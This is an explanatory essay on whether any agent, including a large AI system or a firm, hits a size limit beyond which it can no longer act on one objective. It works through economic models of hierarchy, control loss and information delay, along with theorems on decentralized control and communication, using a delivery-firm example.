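# Is There a Limit to the Size of a Single Coherent Agent?

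## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In economics, decision theory and research on artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can describe well as choosing actions to bring about some outcome. People are the standard case. Companies, states, insect colonies and AI systems fit the description to varying degrees, and all of them consist of parts. Some writers argue that no agent can keep adding parts forever and still act as one. They say that communication, computation and supervision take more resources as a system grows, and that past some point it breaks up into parts that pursue their own objectives. Economists have discussed a version of this since the 1930s, as a puzzle about why companies stop growing. Writers on AI took it up because people can copy an AI system exactly and link the copies closely, so what limits a company or an empire may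 not limit a large AI system.

For example, a delivery firm with one driver needs no coordination, because the same person owns the van, takes the orders and picks the route. With ten drivers, someone must decide who takes which street, and there are 45 pairs of drivers who might get in each other's way. With a million, there are about 500 billion pairs. If a dispatcher needs one minute a day for each driver, one dispatcher can cover 480 drivers in an eight-hour shift. A million drivers would then need more than 2,000 dispatchers, who would also have to agree among themselves.

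A system's *coordination cost* is the time, effort and error involved in making its parts act together. Some of it comes from *bounded computation*, the limits on any real decision-maker's time, memory and processing power. Some of it is *control loss*, the share of a leader's intention that disappears as instructions pass down a hierarchy. For example, a founder wants careful service, but the regional director hears "fewer complaints" and the driver hears "get a signature".

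The one-driver firm is roughly a *unitary agent*, an agent whose parts all serve one objective and have no goals that compete with it. A firm of a million people could have thousands making decisions and still be unitary, provided they all decided to serve the firm's objective. A *complexity ceiling* is a size or complexity beyond which a system can no longer act as a unitary agent. The dispute is over whether such a ceiling exists and, if so, where it lies.

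A ceiling can be fixed or movable. A *movable ceiling* rises or falls as communication, computing or monitoring improves. Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) describes one. It asks why one big firm does not carry on all production, given that organising work inside a firm saves the expense of finding prices and negotiating contracts. Its answer is that each extra transaction tends to cost more to organise than the last, and that the person in charge makes more mistakes as transactions multiply. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. Coase added that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger by making it cheaper to organise across distance. He conceded in a footnote that a telephone would shrink firms if it cut the cost of market dealing more than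 the cost of management. A *fixed ceiling* holds whatever the technology. The speed of light is the obvious candidate for a cause, since no invention will let a dispatcher on Earth reroute a van on Mars in under three minutes.

Coase's limit concerns how much work is profitable to put under one management. A firm may be united when it reaches that limit, or divided by internal conflict when it is much smaller. Evidence that firms stop growing therefore does not by itself show that large firms stop acting as single coherent agents.

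### What it means for an objective to decompose

Head office cannot route a million people, so it gives each depot a target. We could then say that the firm's objective has decomposed, but that could describe three different situations.

In the mildest case, the Leeds depot has an *assigned objective*, a target that the whole gives to a part and can revise, such as clearing certain postcodes by six o'clock. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes how a part treats such a target when it holds it purely as a means. In its example, a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success has to make a chocolate cake. Someone who cared only about the cake might seize all the eggs and counter space. The chef leaves them available, because other dishes will need them, and puts the spare eggs where the other cooks will look. The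 small goal carries unstated constraints about staying predictable and not making the other tasks harder. A Leeds manager who treats the depot's target this way lends vans to Bradford on a slack day without being told to.

One commenter on the essay objected that the chefs behave well because they already share a goal, and that the story leaves out the restaurant's owner, who steers them towards it. That seems right, and it means that a part keeps its assigned objective only while something ties that part to the purpose of the whole. The tie can be tighter or looser. The post *managed vs unmanaged agency* argues that the more closely an agent manages its *subagents*, the parts of it that themselves fit the description of an agent, the more they become its instruments.

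Assigned objectives can look like competition. Another commenter on the chef essay imagined being a single AI that controlled everything but couldn't plan every robot's motions jointly. It could set internal prices for iron ore and robot-hours and let each local decision "make money" at those prices. This would look like a market to an outsider, but the prices would be a method of calculation inside one agent. The delivery firm uses the same method when it charges depots for the hours they use a van. The method works most easily where the firm has what Herbert Simon called *near-decomposability*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts, as when vans in Leeds often obstruct each other but rarely meet a van from Bristol.

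A *proxy objective* is an assigned objective that only approximates what the whole wants, so pursuing it can do harm. For example, head office wants customers to come back but cannot measure that by depot, so it sets a target for parcels per hour. Drivers begin to leave boxes in the rain and delay deliveries to remote farms. The Leeds depot is doing what head office asked and has not turned against the firm. Whether the firm is still unitary depends on whether it can correct the problem. If complaints reach head office and a new target changes what the drivers do, the firm has made a mistake and repaired it. If the complaints never arrive, or the damage builds up faster than anyone can rewrite targets, the firm works against itself for as long as that lasts.

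An *independent objective* is a goal that a part keeps pursuing even when doing so harms the whole. The Leeds manager hides spare vans from head office because a large fleet brings status, and keeps hiding them after an explicit order to release them. The firm now contains a competing goal, so by definition it is no longer a unitary agent.

From outside, the wet parcels and the hidden vans may look alike, since both cost the firm money. The firm can tell them apart by changing the instruction, explaining why, and watching what the depot does. The categories can also blur over time. If head office promotes managers on parcels per hour for twenty years, it will have managers who care about parcels per hour, and they may defend the measure against anyone who tries to replace it.

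### The argument in steps

With these terms the case against large unitary agents can be set out as follows.

1. Coordination costs rise as a system grows.
2. They eventually exceed the gains from deciding everything together.
3. A system that grows beyond that size must therefore delegate decisions to its parts.
4. Parts that make decisions acquire goals of their own.
5. So no large unitary agent exists.

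Coordination becomes harder as an agent grows, partly for mathematical and physical reasons. Theorems can set a minimum on the computation or messages that a joint decision requires, and the speed of light sets a minimum on delay. Records of firms and teams show how difficult coordination is in practice. Whether this difficulty eventually outweighs the gains from size is a separate, quantitative question, and most of the models for it come from economics. Results about the difficulty alone cannot answer it, because the gains may be growing too.

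The step to delegation draws on bounded computation and on how brains, bodies and companies divide their work. But a system that reaches the size where central decisions are no longer worthwhile can stop growing, as Coase's firms do. Its size is then limited, but it does not decompose. The argument therefore applies only to systems that have a reason to keep growing past that size, such as rivals who would otherwise overtake them.

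The argument depends mostly on the claim that parts acquire their own goals. Beren Millidge's talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) gives the stock example of a general whom the pharaoh sends to conquer territory and who wonders about becoming pharaoh instead. But the general had ambitions before the pharaoh delegated anything, and the same is true of every depot manager. It is therefore hard to tell from human organisations whether delegation creates rival goals or only gives people room to pursue goals they already had. Cells in a body and copies of an AI model are better tests because they can start with far fewer conflicting goals. Decision theory is also relevant because it can help explain when a group of agents with different goals will act as one.

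The conclusion then depends on how strictly one reads "unitary". On a literal reading, a firm with a million staff is not unitary if one driver steals, and a person is not unitary if they break a diet. The conclusion is true on that reading, but not very interesting. The version worth arguing about is that *coherence*, the degree to which behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals, must fall as systems grow. Studies measure coherence in different ways, and a system that scores low on one measure may not score low on another.

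### Agents assembled from separate components

A further weakness of the claim that a part which decides must also want something is that deciding and wanting may be separable. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who write about the forms future AI systems might take, split agency into four components: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. A person has all four together. Someone who wants tea knows where the kettle is, works out that they need to go downstairs, and can walk there. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that this is only one of many possible arrangements. When a patient is in a coma, the goals are the patient's and the doctor provides the other three components. A management consultant makes plans for a client's goals, and doing this well largely means setting aside the consultant's own.

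Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "unitary" for an agent that cannot practically be taken apart, such as a single person or a single AI model. This differs from the sense defined earlier, which is having no competing goals inside. The delivery firm's charter supplies its goal, scanners in the vans supply awareness, drivers supply the capacity to act, and routing software plans. Anyone can separate these components, so the firm is not unitary in their sense. It may still be unitary in the earlier sense, because the software produces a route to whatever address it receives and has no preference among addresses. If the firm can delegate to components like this software, it can hand over enormous numbers of decisions without creating a rival goal.

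It is unclear how far this goes. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that it may be hard to build a strong general-purpose planner without some goal-directedness, which would make ulterior motives possible. Software that negotiated with suppliers, hired drivers and chose which cities to enter would be a harder case than a routing program, which is a narrow planner.

### Why a singleton need not be unitary

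Discussions of very large agents often turn to the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy, including internal ones, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be one enormous unitary agent. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine.

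Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Suppose the delivery firm buys every competitor and then licenses its routes to franchisees, who undercut each other and lie to head office about their costs. The franchisees have their own objectives, but the delivery business still has something like a singleton at the top as long as head office sets the fees, draws the territories and can stop anyone from founding a rival. Bostrom's definition also allows a singleton with no head office, formed when all advanced cultures come to hold the same values.

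So even if no large unitary agent can exist, a singleton still might. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. The resources needed for coordination still matter to that forecast, and he noted that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden for some singletons. A singleton would be ruled out if supervision took so many resources that the top could no longer contain threats from within. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, states the requirement a little differently, as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent". How much internal conflict that permits depends on how one interprets "roughly".

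### The main camps

Economists who follow Coase hold that the cost of organising limits the size of firms, and that this limit shifts with technology. Others expect AI to raise the limit a great deal, including Wei Dai in the 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Millidge in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), and the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. That essay forecasts companies that resemble "a unified intelligence" from outside. Those who reason from coherence theorems expect capable systems to act on one consistent ranking of outcomes. *Why Subagents?* summarises the theorems as showing that a system that does not do so is wasting resources or open to exploitation. Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit and Kaj Sotala treat agents as built out of smaller agents, and *Hierarchical Agency* gives the example of the human body, its organs and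 its cells. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspects that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, and treats this as something to measure. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), think the idea of one titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through many minds that cooperate, compete and check one another.

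## Economic models of how large a hierarchy can grow

Coase's account depends on the cost of organising rising as a firm grows. It is not obvious why it should, since a delivery company that doubles in size can buy twice as many vans and hire twice as many managers. Nicholas Kaldor argued in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934) that the extra managers do not help. His reason, quoted in Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999), is that coordination requires comparing every decision with all the others that the firm makes or is likely to make, so each one must "pass through a single brain". On this view, a firm can multiply every input except coordination. Kaldor also observed that firms need coordination only where conditions change. A delivery firm in a town where nothing ever changed could plan its routes once and keep using them.

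*Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (Cristiano, 2015) describes the politics behind such arguments. In the 1920s a popular movement for "rationalisation" wanted to merge British industry into larger units. Several economists in London and Cambridge replied that bigger firms were not always more efficient, because the returns to management eventually fall. The American economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, gave a theoretical reason to look for a limit. He pointed out that the prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to expand forever, so some equally strong force must make large firms less efficient.

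Coase's limit on firm size depends on the cost of buying outside as well as the cost of organising inside, so it can change even when nothing about the firm's managers has. One of his examples is a sales tax, which makes firms larger because it applies to sales between firms but not to transfers within one. We need a model of the firm's internal organisation to learn whether coordination itself has a limit.

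### Control loss and the number of levels

The best-known model comes from Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). It starts from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. In one chain, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it. Messages in a hierarchy pass along similar chains, with managers summarising reports on the way up and interpreting orders on the way down. The person at the top also has limited working hours, and can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones. Williamson called both effects control loss, and held that it would occur even if all subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted.

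In the model, each manager has *s* subordinates and the firm has *n* levels, with the boss as the first level and the production workers as the last, so there are sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. At each step down, only a fraction *a* of the intended effect survives, so a production worker delivers aⁿ⁻¹ of what the boss intended. A fully effective worker would earn the firm a margin *m*, the price of the output less all costs except wages. The firm therefore earns m(as)ⁿ⁻¹ before paying wages.

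Production workers receive a wage *w*, and pay rises by a factor *b* with each level above them. Each level has *s* times fewer people than the one below it, so its wage bill is only b/s times as large. Adding up all the levels gives a total of about w·sⁿ/(s − b), and the firm's surplus is

m(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w·sⁿ/(s − b)

This is the net revenue equation that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate from Williamson's article, with price and non-wage costs combined into *m*. One more level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but multiplies useful output only by *as*. If we treat *n* as continuous, the surplus peaks where a small increase in *n* adds as much to earnings as to wages, which means m(as)ⁿ⁻¹ ln(as) = w·sⁿ ln s/(s − b), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by m·sⁿ⁻¹ ln(as) gives the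 condition for the best number of levels:

aⁿ⁻¹ = (w/m) × s/(s − b) × ln s/ln(as)

For example, suppose that every manager has ten subordinates, pay rises by 30 percent per level, wages are 60 percent of the margin, and each level passes on 90 percent of what it receives. With the margin set to 1, the firm's accounts look like this:

| Levels | Production workers | Useful output | Wage bill | Surplus |
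|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 81 | 69 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 729 | 689 | 40 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6,561 | 6,896 | −335 |

The best firm has four levels and about a thousand production workers, and one more level would ruin it. If each level passes on 95 percent, the best number of levels rises to eight, with ten million production workers. At about 96.5 percent, the best firm needs ten billion workers, more than the population of the world, and at 99 percent it has 37 levels and 10³⁶ workers. So a difference of a few percentage points in fidelity determines whether the model predicts a mid-sized company or no practical limit on size.

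In all three cases the boss's intention has shrunk to between 70 and 73 percent by the time it reaches the bottom. The firm can lose a little under a third of it in total, and *a* determines how many levels that takes. The tolerable loss depends on the firm's margin. If wages were 80 percent of the margin instead of 60, the best firm with *a* at 0.95 would shrink from ten million production workers to ten. The managers' pay hardly affects the best size, because it adds about 15 percent to the production wage bill however many levels the firm has. If *a* were exactly 1, every additional worker would bring in the same surplus and there would be no best size.

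A firm might try to avoid control loss by giving each manager more subordinates, so that it needs fewer levels. But each subordinate then gets less of the manager's time, and *a* may fall. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note that total control loss can rise or fall, depending on whether more is lost by dividing a manager's attention among more people or by adding a level.

They also think Williamson was too optimistic, because he treated *a* as constant over time. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers, and then gives worse orders, even though the subordinate is always honest and obedient. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of a hundred decision periods, and it collapsed in the other two when the runs were longer. They conjecture from this that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

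But the collapse depends heavily on one modelling choice. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control varied but never collapsed. The collapse appeared when van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn raised that relationship to the power 1.2. They based the change on experiments in which people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't establish the right exponent for a firm. The two researchers write that the model "does not prove anything", though it does show how honest errors could compound.

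### Delay and the age of information

Managers lose information in Williamson's model, but in another family of models they keep all of it and take time to process it. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many managers it employs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

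Suppose that a manager can combine two reports into one in a day. One manager working alone would need 1,023 days to combine 1,024 reports. With 512 managers working in parallel, 512 reports would remain after the first day, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth. In general, *N* reports take about log₂ *N* days. Hiring more managers cannot shorten this, because whoever combines the last two reports has to wait for them to be produced. The delay grows slowly, since a million reports take only about twenty days, but it never stops growing. This makes Kaldor's argument more precise. Even when the work is shared so that no single brain is overloaded, a decision that takes everything into account arrives later in a larger organisation.

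Van Zandt and Radner call the general version an "iron law of delay". However many people process the information, there is a limit to how much recent data any one decision can use. They give the example of *n* firms that must each choose the better of two projects. If one administrator can compare two projects in one period, *n* administrators can make all the choices in a single period. If the firms merge and want the best *n* of all 2*n* projects, the choice takes more than log₂ *n* periods, because some comparisons depend on the results of others. The merged firm has a harder problem than the separate firms did, and the benefit of solving it would have to outweigh the delay.

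Delay matters when conditions change. Suppose that demand at each depot of the delivery firm is independent of demand at the others, and that 90 percent of any departure from the average carries over to the next day. A forecast from yesterday's figure then leaves 19 percent of the variation in today's demand unexplained. A firm with 1,024 depots that adds up all its figures before acting has to use figures eleven days old, which leave 90 percent unexplained, so its forecast is hardly better than assuming that every day is average. The depots would do much better as 1,024 separate businesses, each using its own figure from yesterday.

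A firm could add a few recent figures in the last steps of the calculation. Van Zandt and Radner allow for this and prove that most of the data a very large firm uses must still be old when demands are independent and the cost of an error rises with its square. As such a firm grows, its average cost approaches that of a firm that processes no information.

The large firm can copy the small ones by letting each depot make its own forecast, but to set total output centrally it must then add up 1,024 forecasts, which brings the delay back. If it doesn't add them up, it has turned itself into many small firms with one owner. To check that delay is the cause, Van Zandt and Radner compare this firm with one that has to pay for data but can compute instantly. Copying works in that case, and for the same independent demands a large firm does exactly as well per depot as a small one. Their model leaves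 out incentives, so the large firm does worse under delay even though every manager is loyal and hides nothing.

The result reverses if the depots have enough in common. Suppose each depot's demand is the same national trend plus local noise, and a given percentage error costs the same per depot in a firm of any size. Then a large firm can forecast the trend from a few depots and scale the answer up. It spreads the cost of one forecast over more depots, so average cost keeps falling as the firm grows. Delay therefore limits size when a decision needs fresh information from every part of the firm, but not when a small sample is enough.

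In these models a firm either makes one central decision or splits up completely. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* considers an intermediate case, a hierarchy whose lower offices make some decisions themselves. Such hierarchies can grow larger, but their size is still limited, because in a large enough hierarchy the information reaching the top office is so old that the office contributes less than it costs to run. The best hierarchy becomes smaller and more decentralised when the environment changes faster, and larger when managers process information faster. Better information technology might speed up both the environment and the managers. Van Zandt and Radner point out that it can also speed up a firm's competitors, which makes a given delay more costly, so faster computers need not mean larger firms.

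### Passing only the hard problems upward

Unlike the reports in Radner's model, most questions in a real organisation don't have to reach the top. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models a firm in which workers learn to deal with common problems and ask someone more knowledgeable only when they are stuck. Teaching every worker to handle rare problems would be expensive, and most would seldom use what they learned. The firm instead pays a few specialists to learn to solve the rare problems, and accepts the cost of the time they spend answering questions.

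Suppose that each level solves 90 percent of the problems it receives, and that a manager can handle as many problems a day as a driver meets. A thousand drivers then need 100 first-level managers, 10 above them and one at the top, 111 in all. A million drivers need 111,111. Both firms have one manager for about every nine drivers, and the top manager is no busier in the larger firm. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, describes an older model with a similar result for pay. Martin Beckmann showed in 1960 that administrative wages rise roughly in line with a firm's size, provided that each manager has some minimum number of subordinates and pay differences between levels are limited. Under those conditions, wages alone cannot stop a firm from growing.

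This arrangement works because the problems are separate. A driver with a frozen lock can get an answer without anyone checking what other drivers are doing. But when Leeds and Bristol both want the last spare van, someone has to compare the two requests, and a larger firm may have many more requests to compare. The arrangement also depends on drivers recognising hard problems, because a driver who wrongly believes that an address is routine won't ask the person who knows better. Passing hard problems upward therefore allows a firm to grow very large where its work consists of separate cases, but it doesn't remove the delay in making joint decisions.

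### Which assumptions create the ceiling

Williamson gets his ceiling by assuming that losses multiply at every level and nothing repairs them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller rejected this assumption in 1980, in a model where monitoring corrects messages as they travel and organisations can grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring can never make a copy more faithful than the version it came from. They are right about a chain in which each person sees only the previous version, like the one that turned the owl into a cat. But organisations can add other routes, such as letting a driver read the founder's original memo or having the founder spend a day in a van. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates several such additions, including mentoring and a second, parallel hierarchy, in organisations of three to eleven levels.

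Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that some information will always have to pass between the bottom and the top, and people will always garble a little of it, so *a* can never equal 1. This may well be true, but it doesn't establish a ceiling low enough for anyone to reach. In Williamson's model, an *a* of 0.99 permits more workers than there have ever been people. Identical AI copies that could read the same original instruction might have an even higher *a*. Showing that a ceiling matters in practice would require measuring *a*.

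Other economists, including Calvo and Wellisz (1978), challenged the assumption about supervision. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* treats control loss as reduced effort. Employees who know when their manager is watching can work only at those times. A manager who does the same has less time to watch the people below, so effort shrinks from level to level. But if employees can't tell when someone is watching, they have a reason to work all day. Calvo and Wellisz found that the height of the hierarchy then doesn't limit the size of the firm.

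This reply is disputed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that Camacho and White's later paper, *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981), refuted it mathematically. Goubko and Mishin still include it among the main results in their review, and add that Yingyi Qian's 1994 model, in which managers both supervise and produce, also has no limit on growth. Even if the reply is correct, it addresses only shirking, not garbling. Surprise inspections can make a driver work harder at getting signatures, but the driver still won't learn from them that the founder wanted careful service.

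In Goubko and Mishin's own model, whether there is a limit depends on how fast the cost of a manager grows with the size of the unit below. If doubling the unit more than doubles that cost, profit peaks at some size. Otherwise there may be no peak. They cite research on managers' pay that implies the cost rises only about 15 to 32 percent when the unit doubles, which would put real firms in the second case. But they also assume that managers report what they see without distortion, so the model leaves out the mechanism Williamson thought most important.

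Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, take a more general challenge to all of these models from Williamson's later work. Suppose two firms merge and carry on exactly as before, with the new head office intervening only when this would clearly help. The merged firm should do at least as well as the two separate ones, and the same reasoning would justify merging again until one firm was left. Since this doesn't happen, something must prevent head office from intervening only when it should. Holmstrom and Tirole argue that models based on production technology or scarce managerial talent can't explain this, so they look to contracts instead. No contract covers every eventuality, and whoever owns the assets decides what it leaves open. A manager who sells the business to a larger firm loses that power and may invest less in the business afterwards.

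Van Zandt and Radner's model suggests another answer, which bears directly on unitary agents. If two merged businesses carry on exactly as before, they still make their decisions separately, so the merger has created a larger firm but not a larger decision-maker. To find out when intervention would be worthwhile, head office has to collect and compare information from both businesses, which brings back the delay. Selective intervention may therefore remove the limit on how much one owner can hold but not the limit on joint decisions. The contractual explanation, by contrast, depends on managers caring about their own returns, since managers who cared only about the merged firm would have no reason to do less after a change of ownership.

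*Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) also attributes the limit to self-interest. Managers know more than the owner about what the firm can do, and they use that knowledge to keep some of the gains for themselves. The owner can recover part of these gains only by distorting incentives, which makes the firm less efficient. The loss of efficiency depends partly on the length of the hierarchy, and this limits the firm's size. McAfee and McMillan's managers have their own interests from the start, while Van Zandt and Radner's are loyal at every size, so neither model has a loyal manager who acquires a rival goal because the firm has grown.

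## Theorems on computation and communication

The economic models rest on assumptions about managers, wages and competition. Computer scientists and control theorists have proved more general results, which apply to any decision-maker that fits a stated definition. Some of these results show that splitting a decision among several controllers makes it harder, which favours large unitary agents. Others set a minimum on how much a controller must take in or send out, and these could support a limit on an agent's size.

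### One controller or several

Suppose the delivery firm lists every situation it could be in, what it could do in each, how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and what it would earn. This description is a *Markov decision process*, and the task is to find the plan with the highest expected earnings over a fixed period. If one controller always knows which situation the firm is in, a computer can find the best plan in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description.

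Now suppose two depots run the firm with the shared goal of maximizing its total earnings. Each sees only part of the situation, and they can't communicate. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which dates from 2000, that this problem is *NEXP-complete*. NEXP contains the problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could also make lucky guesses, and an NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

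The proof uses a game about tiling a floor. The environment picks two squares at random on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and they lose if the two tiles break the rules, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. The agents can be sure of winning only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole floor. Twenty bits are enough to specify one row among a million, so a game with a short description can require a plan with a trillion entries, one for each square of a million-by-million grid. If the agents could talk after seeing their squares, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together.

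The two depots see less than the single controller did, so some of the difficulty might come from having less information rather than from dividing control. Bernstein and colleagues also considered three or more agents whose combined observations always reveal the exact situation, and the problem is still NEXP-complete. In their proof, the third agent sees everything but can't affect what happens or tell the others what it sees. If the three could pool their observations, they would face the single controller's easy problem again.

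Mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP can't be solved in polynomial time by any algorithm, including future ones. This result doesn't rest on unproved assumptions, as many other claims about hard problems do. Bernstein and colleagues also thought the worst cases would probably take doubly exponential time, but that remains a conjecture.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) showed in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that free messages reduce the general team problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as the problem for a single controller with an incomplete view. They assumed that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that every team member remembers everything.

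Letting agents send messages at a penalty doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a model with such penalties is equivalent to one in which agents can communicate only some of the time. Both include the case of no communication, since the penalty could be so high that no agent ever sends a message. But many real problems are easier than the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers problems where the agents mostly affect separate parts of the world, and identifies some that computers can solve in polynomial time. In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), Goldman and Zilberstein let agents work on separate single-agent problems between messages, which makes planning much easier if the agents stick to certain types of local behaviour. A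 firm whose depots rarely interfere with one another could plan this way, with a daily call to sort out the exceptions.

These theorems support unity wherever communication takes little effort, because agents that can pool their information have an easier problem than agents that can't. They don't set a maximum size, since the hard case already arises with two agents. They also concern finding the exact best plan in the worst case, while a firm may need only a decent plan for ordinary conditions.

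However, the single controller's advantage is smaller than it looks, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of possible situations. A firm with 1,024 depots, each either busy or quiet, has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible situations, or about 10³⁰⁸. No controller could go through them all, so a large central planner must also treat parts of the problem separately. This might lead the firm to delegate, but it wouldn't give the depots goals of their own. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as a group whose members all have the same preferences, and the problem is this hard even for such a team.

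### How much a controller must take in

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a regulator has *R* responses to *D* disturbances, and each response produces a different outcome for every disturbance, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below *D/R*. For example, a dispatcher with ten route plans for 1,000 kinds of morning has to use at least one plan for 100 or more of them. If that plan produces a different result on each kind of morning, there will be at least 100 different results. To get the same result every day, the dispatcher would need 1,000 plans.

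This holds for every regulator that meets the assumption, not just in the worst case. But the assumption is strong. It fails, for example, if the same plan can deliver the parcels on time in both light and heavy rain. The law also doesn't limit size by itself, because a larger firm usually has more responses available. It would limit size only if the number of disturbances that matter grew faster than the number of responses.

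In *Complexity Rising*, an essay from the late 1990s, Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, argued that this might happen in hierarchies because a group steered by one individual can't show more complex coordinated behaviour than that individual can. Hiring more drivers increases what the firm can do in total, but the boss still has to choose what they do together. Suppose the boss picks one of 1,024 possible orders each hour, which is ten bits. If the depots in Leeds and Bristol have no other source of shared information, then watching Leeds for an hour can reveal at most ten bits about what Bristol is doing, however many drivers the firm has.

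Each order can still start something elaborate, since an army may rehearse an operation for months and begin it with one word. The limit is on how many different joint responses the boss can choose among in a given time, so it matters most where conditions change often and in unrehearsed ways. It rises with the amount of information the boss can process, and it applies only to groups that one individual directs. Bar-Yam expected organisations in complex environments to rely more on connections between their members and less on a chain of command. Depots that settled their clashes directly with one another would not be bound by the boss's ten-bit limit, and they could all still serve the firm.

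Control theorists proved a more exact result around 2000, the *data-rate theorem*. For example, a blindfolded person might balance a broom while a friend calls out how far it is leaning. Uncorrected, the lean quadruples every second. If the person knows the lean to within one degree, they can correct for the known part, but after a second the uncertainty grows to four degrees. A one-bit message, such as "left half" or "right half" of that range, reduces it to two degrees, and a two-bit message reduces it to one. Two bits a second would only offset this growth, and every gust of wind adds more uncertainty, so the friend has to send more than two bits a second, however cleverly they design their code.

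In general, if a deviation grows by a factor *a* in each time step, the controller must receive more than log₂ *a* bits per step to keep it bounded. A system with several unstable variables needs the sum of these rates. For linear systems with bounded disturbances, any rate above this minimum is enough, though good performance may take more. This limits what a controller can stabilise through a given channel, so it restricts an agent's size if the channel can't grow.

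The required rates can be modest. A central controller balancing a million such brooms would need a little over two million bits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. The controller could also avoid sending any corrections by giving each broom to someone who can see it. Each holder's assigned objective would be to keep one broom upright, and the theorem gives no reason for the holder to want anything else.

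### Arranging decision-makers of limited capacity

Gottwald and Braun (2018) studied how to combine several units when no single unit can take in enough to decide alone. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, they modeled each unit as having a set of habits that it can depart from only by a limited number of bits on average, and computed how well different arrangements of units could perform.

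One of Gottwald and Braun's examples is a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, each with its own best answer. An operator working alone would need log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits per call to answer perfectly. They gave the first of ten units 1.6 bits, enough to tell three topics apart, and the other nine only 0.1 bits each. Strict hierarchies did best in this comparison. In one, the first unit sorted calls by topic, three more sorted them by subtopic, and six specialists answered them.

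Two other arrangements did much worse. In one, only the first unit heard the customer and the others relied on its summary. In the other, eight units heard the customer but could only advise a final unit that made every decision. Williamson's hierarchies have a similar weakness, since the people at the bottom act on summaries of summaries. The best arrangement also depended on how capacity was divided among the units. When the first unit had only one bit of capacity and the second had 0.5 bits, having two units sort calls side by side worked better.

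Gottwald and Braun then compared arrangements of up to three steps and ten units, using twelve payoff functions and 148 sets of capacity limits. The six arrangements that performed best on average were all strict hierarchies, with specialists under coordinators. A single unit that did everything also performed well when it had more capacity than the other units. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that most of their units had equal capacity, which favours arrangements that spread the work evenly.

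These results are averages over selected cases, not worst-case bounds, and ten units are too few to reveal a maximum size. They concern efficiency, and they support the argument's step from limited capacity to delegation, but not its step from delegation to rival goals, because every unit serves the same payoff function. The billing specialist answers only billing questions because it has a narrow set of habits, and it would gain nothing by taking calls from the others.

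### The cost of allocating and agreeing

Some decisions require a lot of communication even between two parties. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that the number of bits needed to divide *L* different items efficiently can grow exponentially with *L*. Suppose that depots in Leeds and Bristol share a fleet. A refrigerated van may be useless without the truck with the lift, so each depot may have a separate value for every combination of vehicles. Finding the best division of 20 vehicles can require at least 184,756 bits of communication, and 40 vehicles can require about 138 billion.

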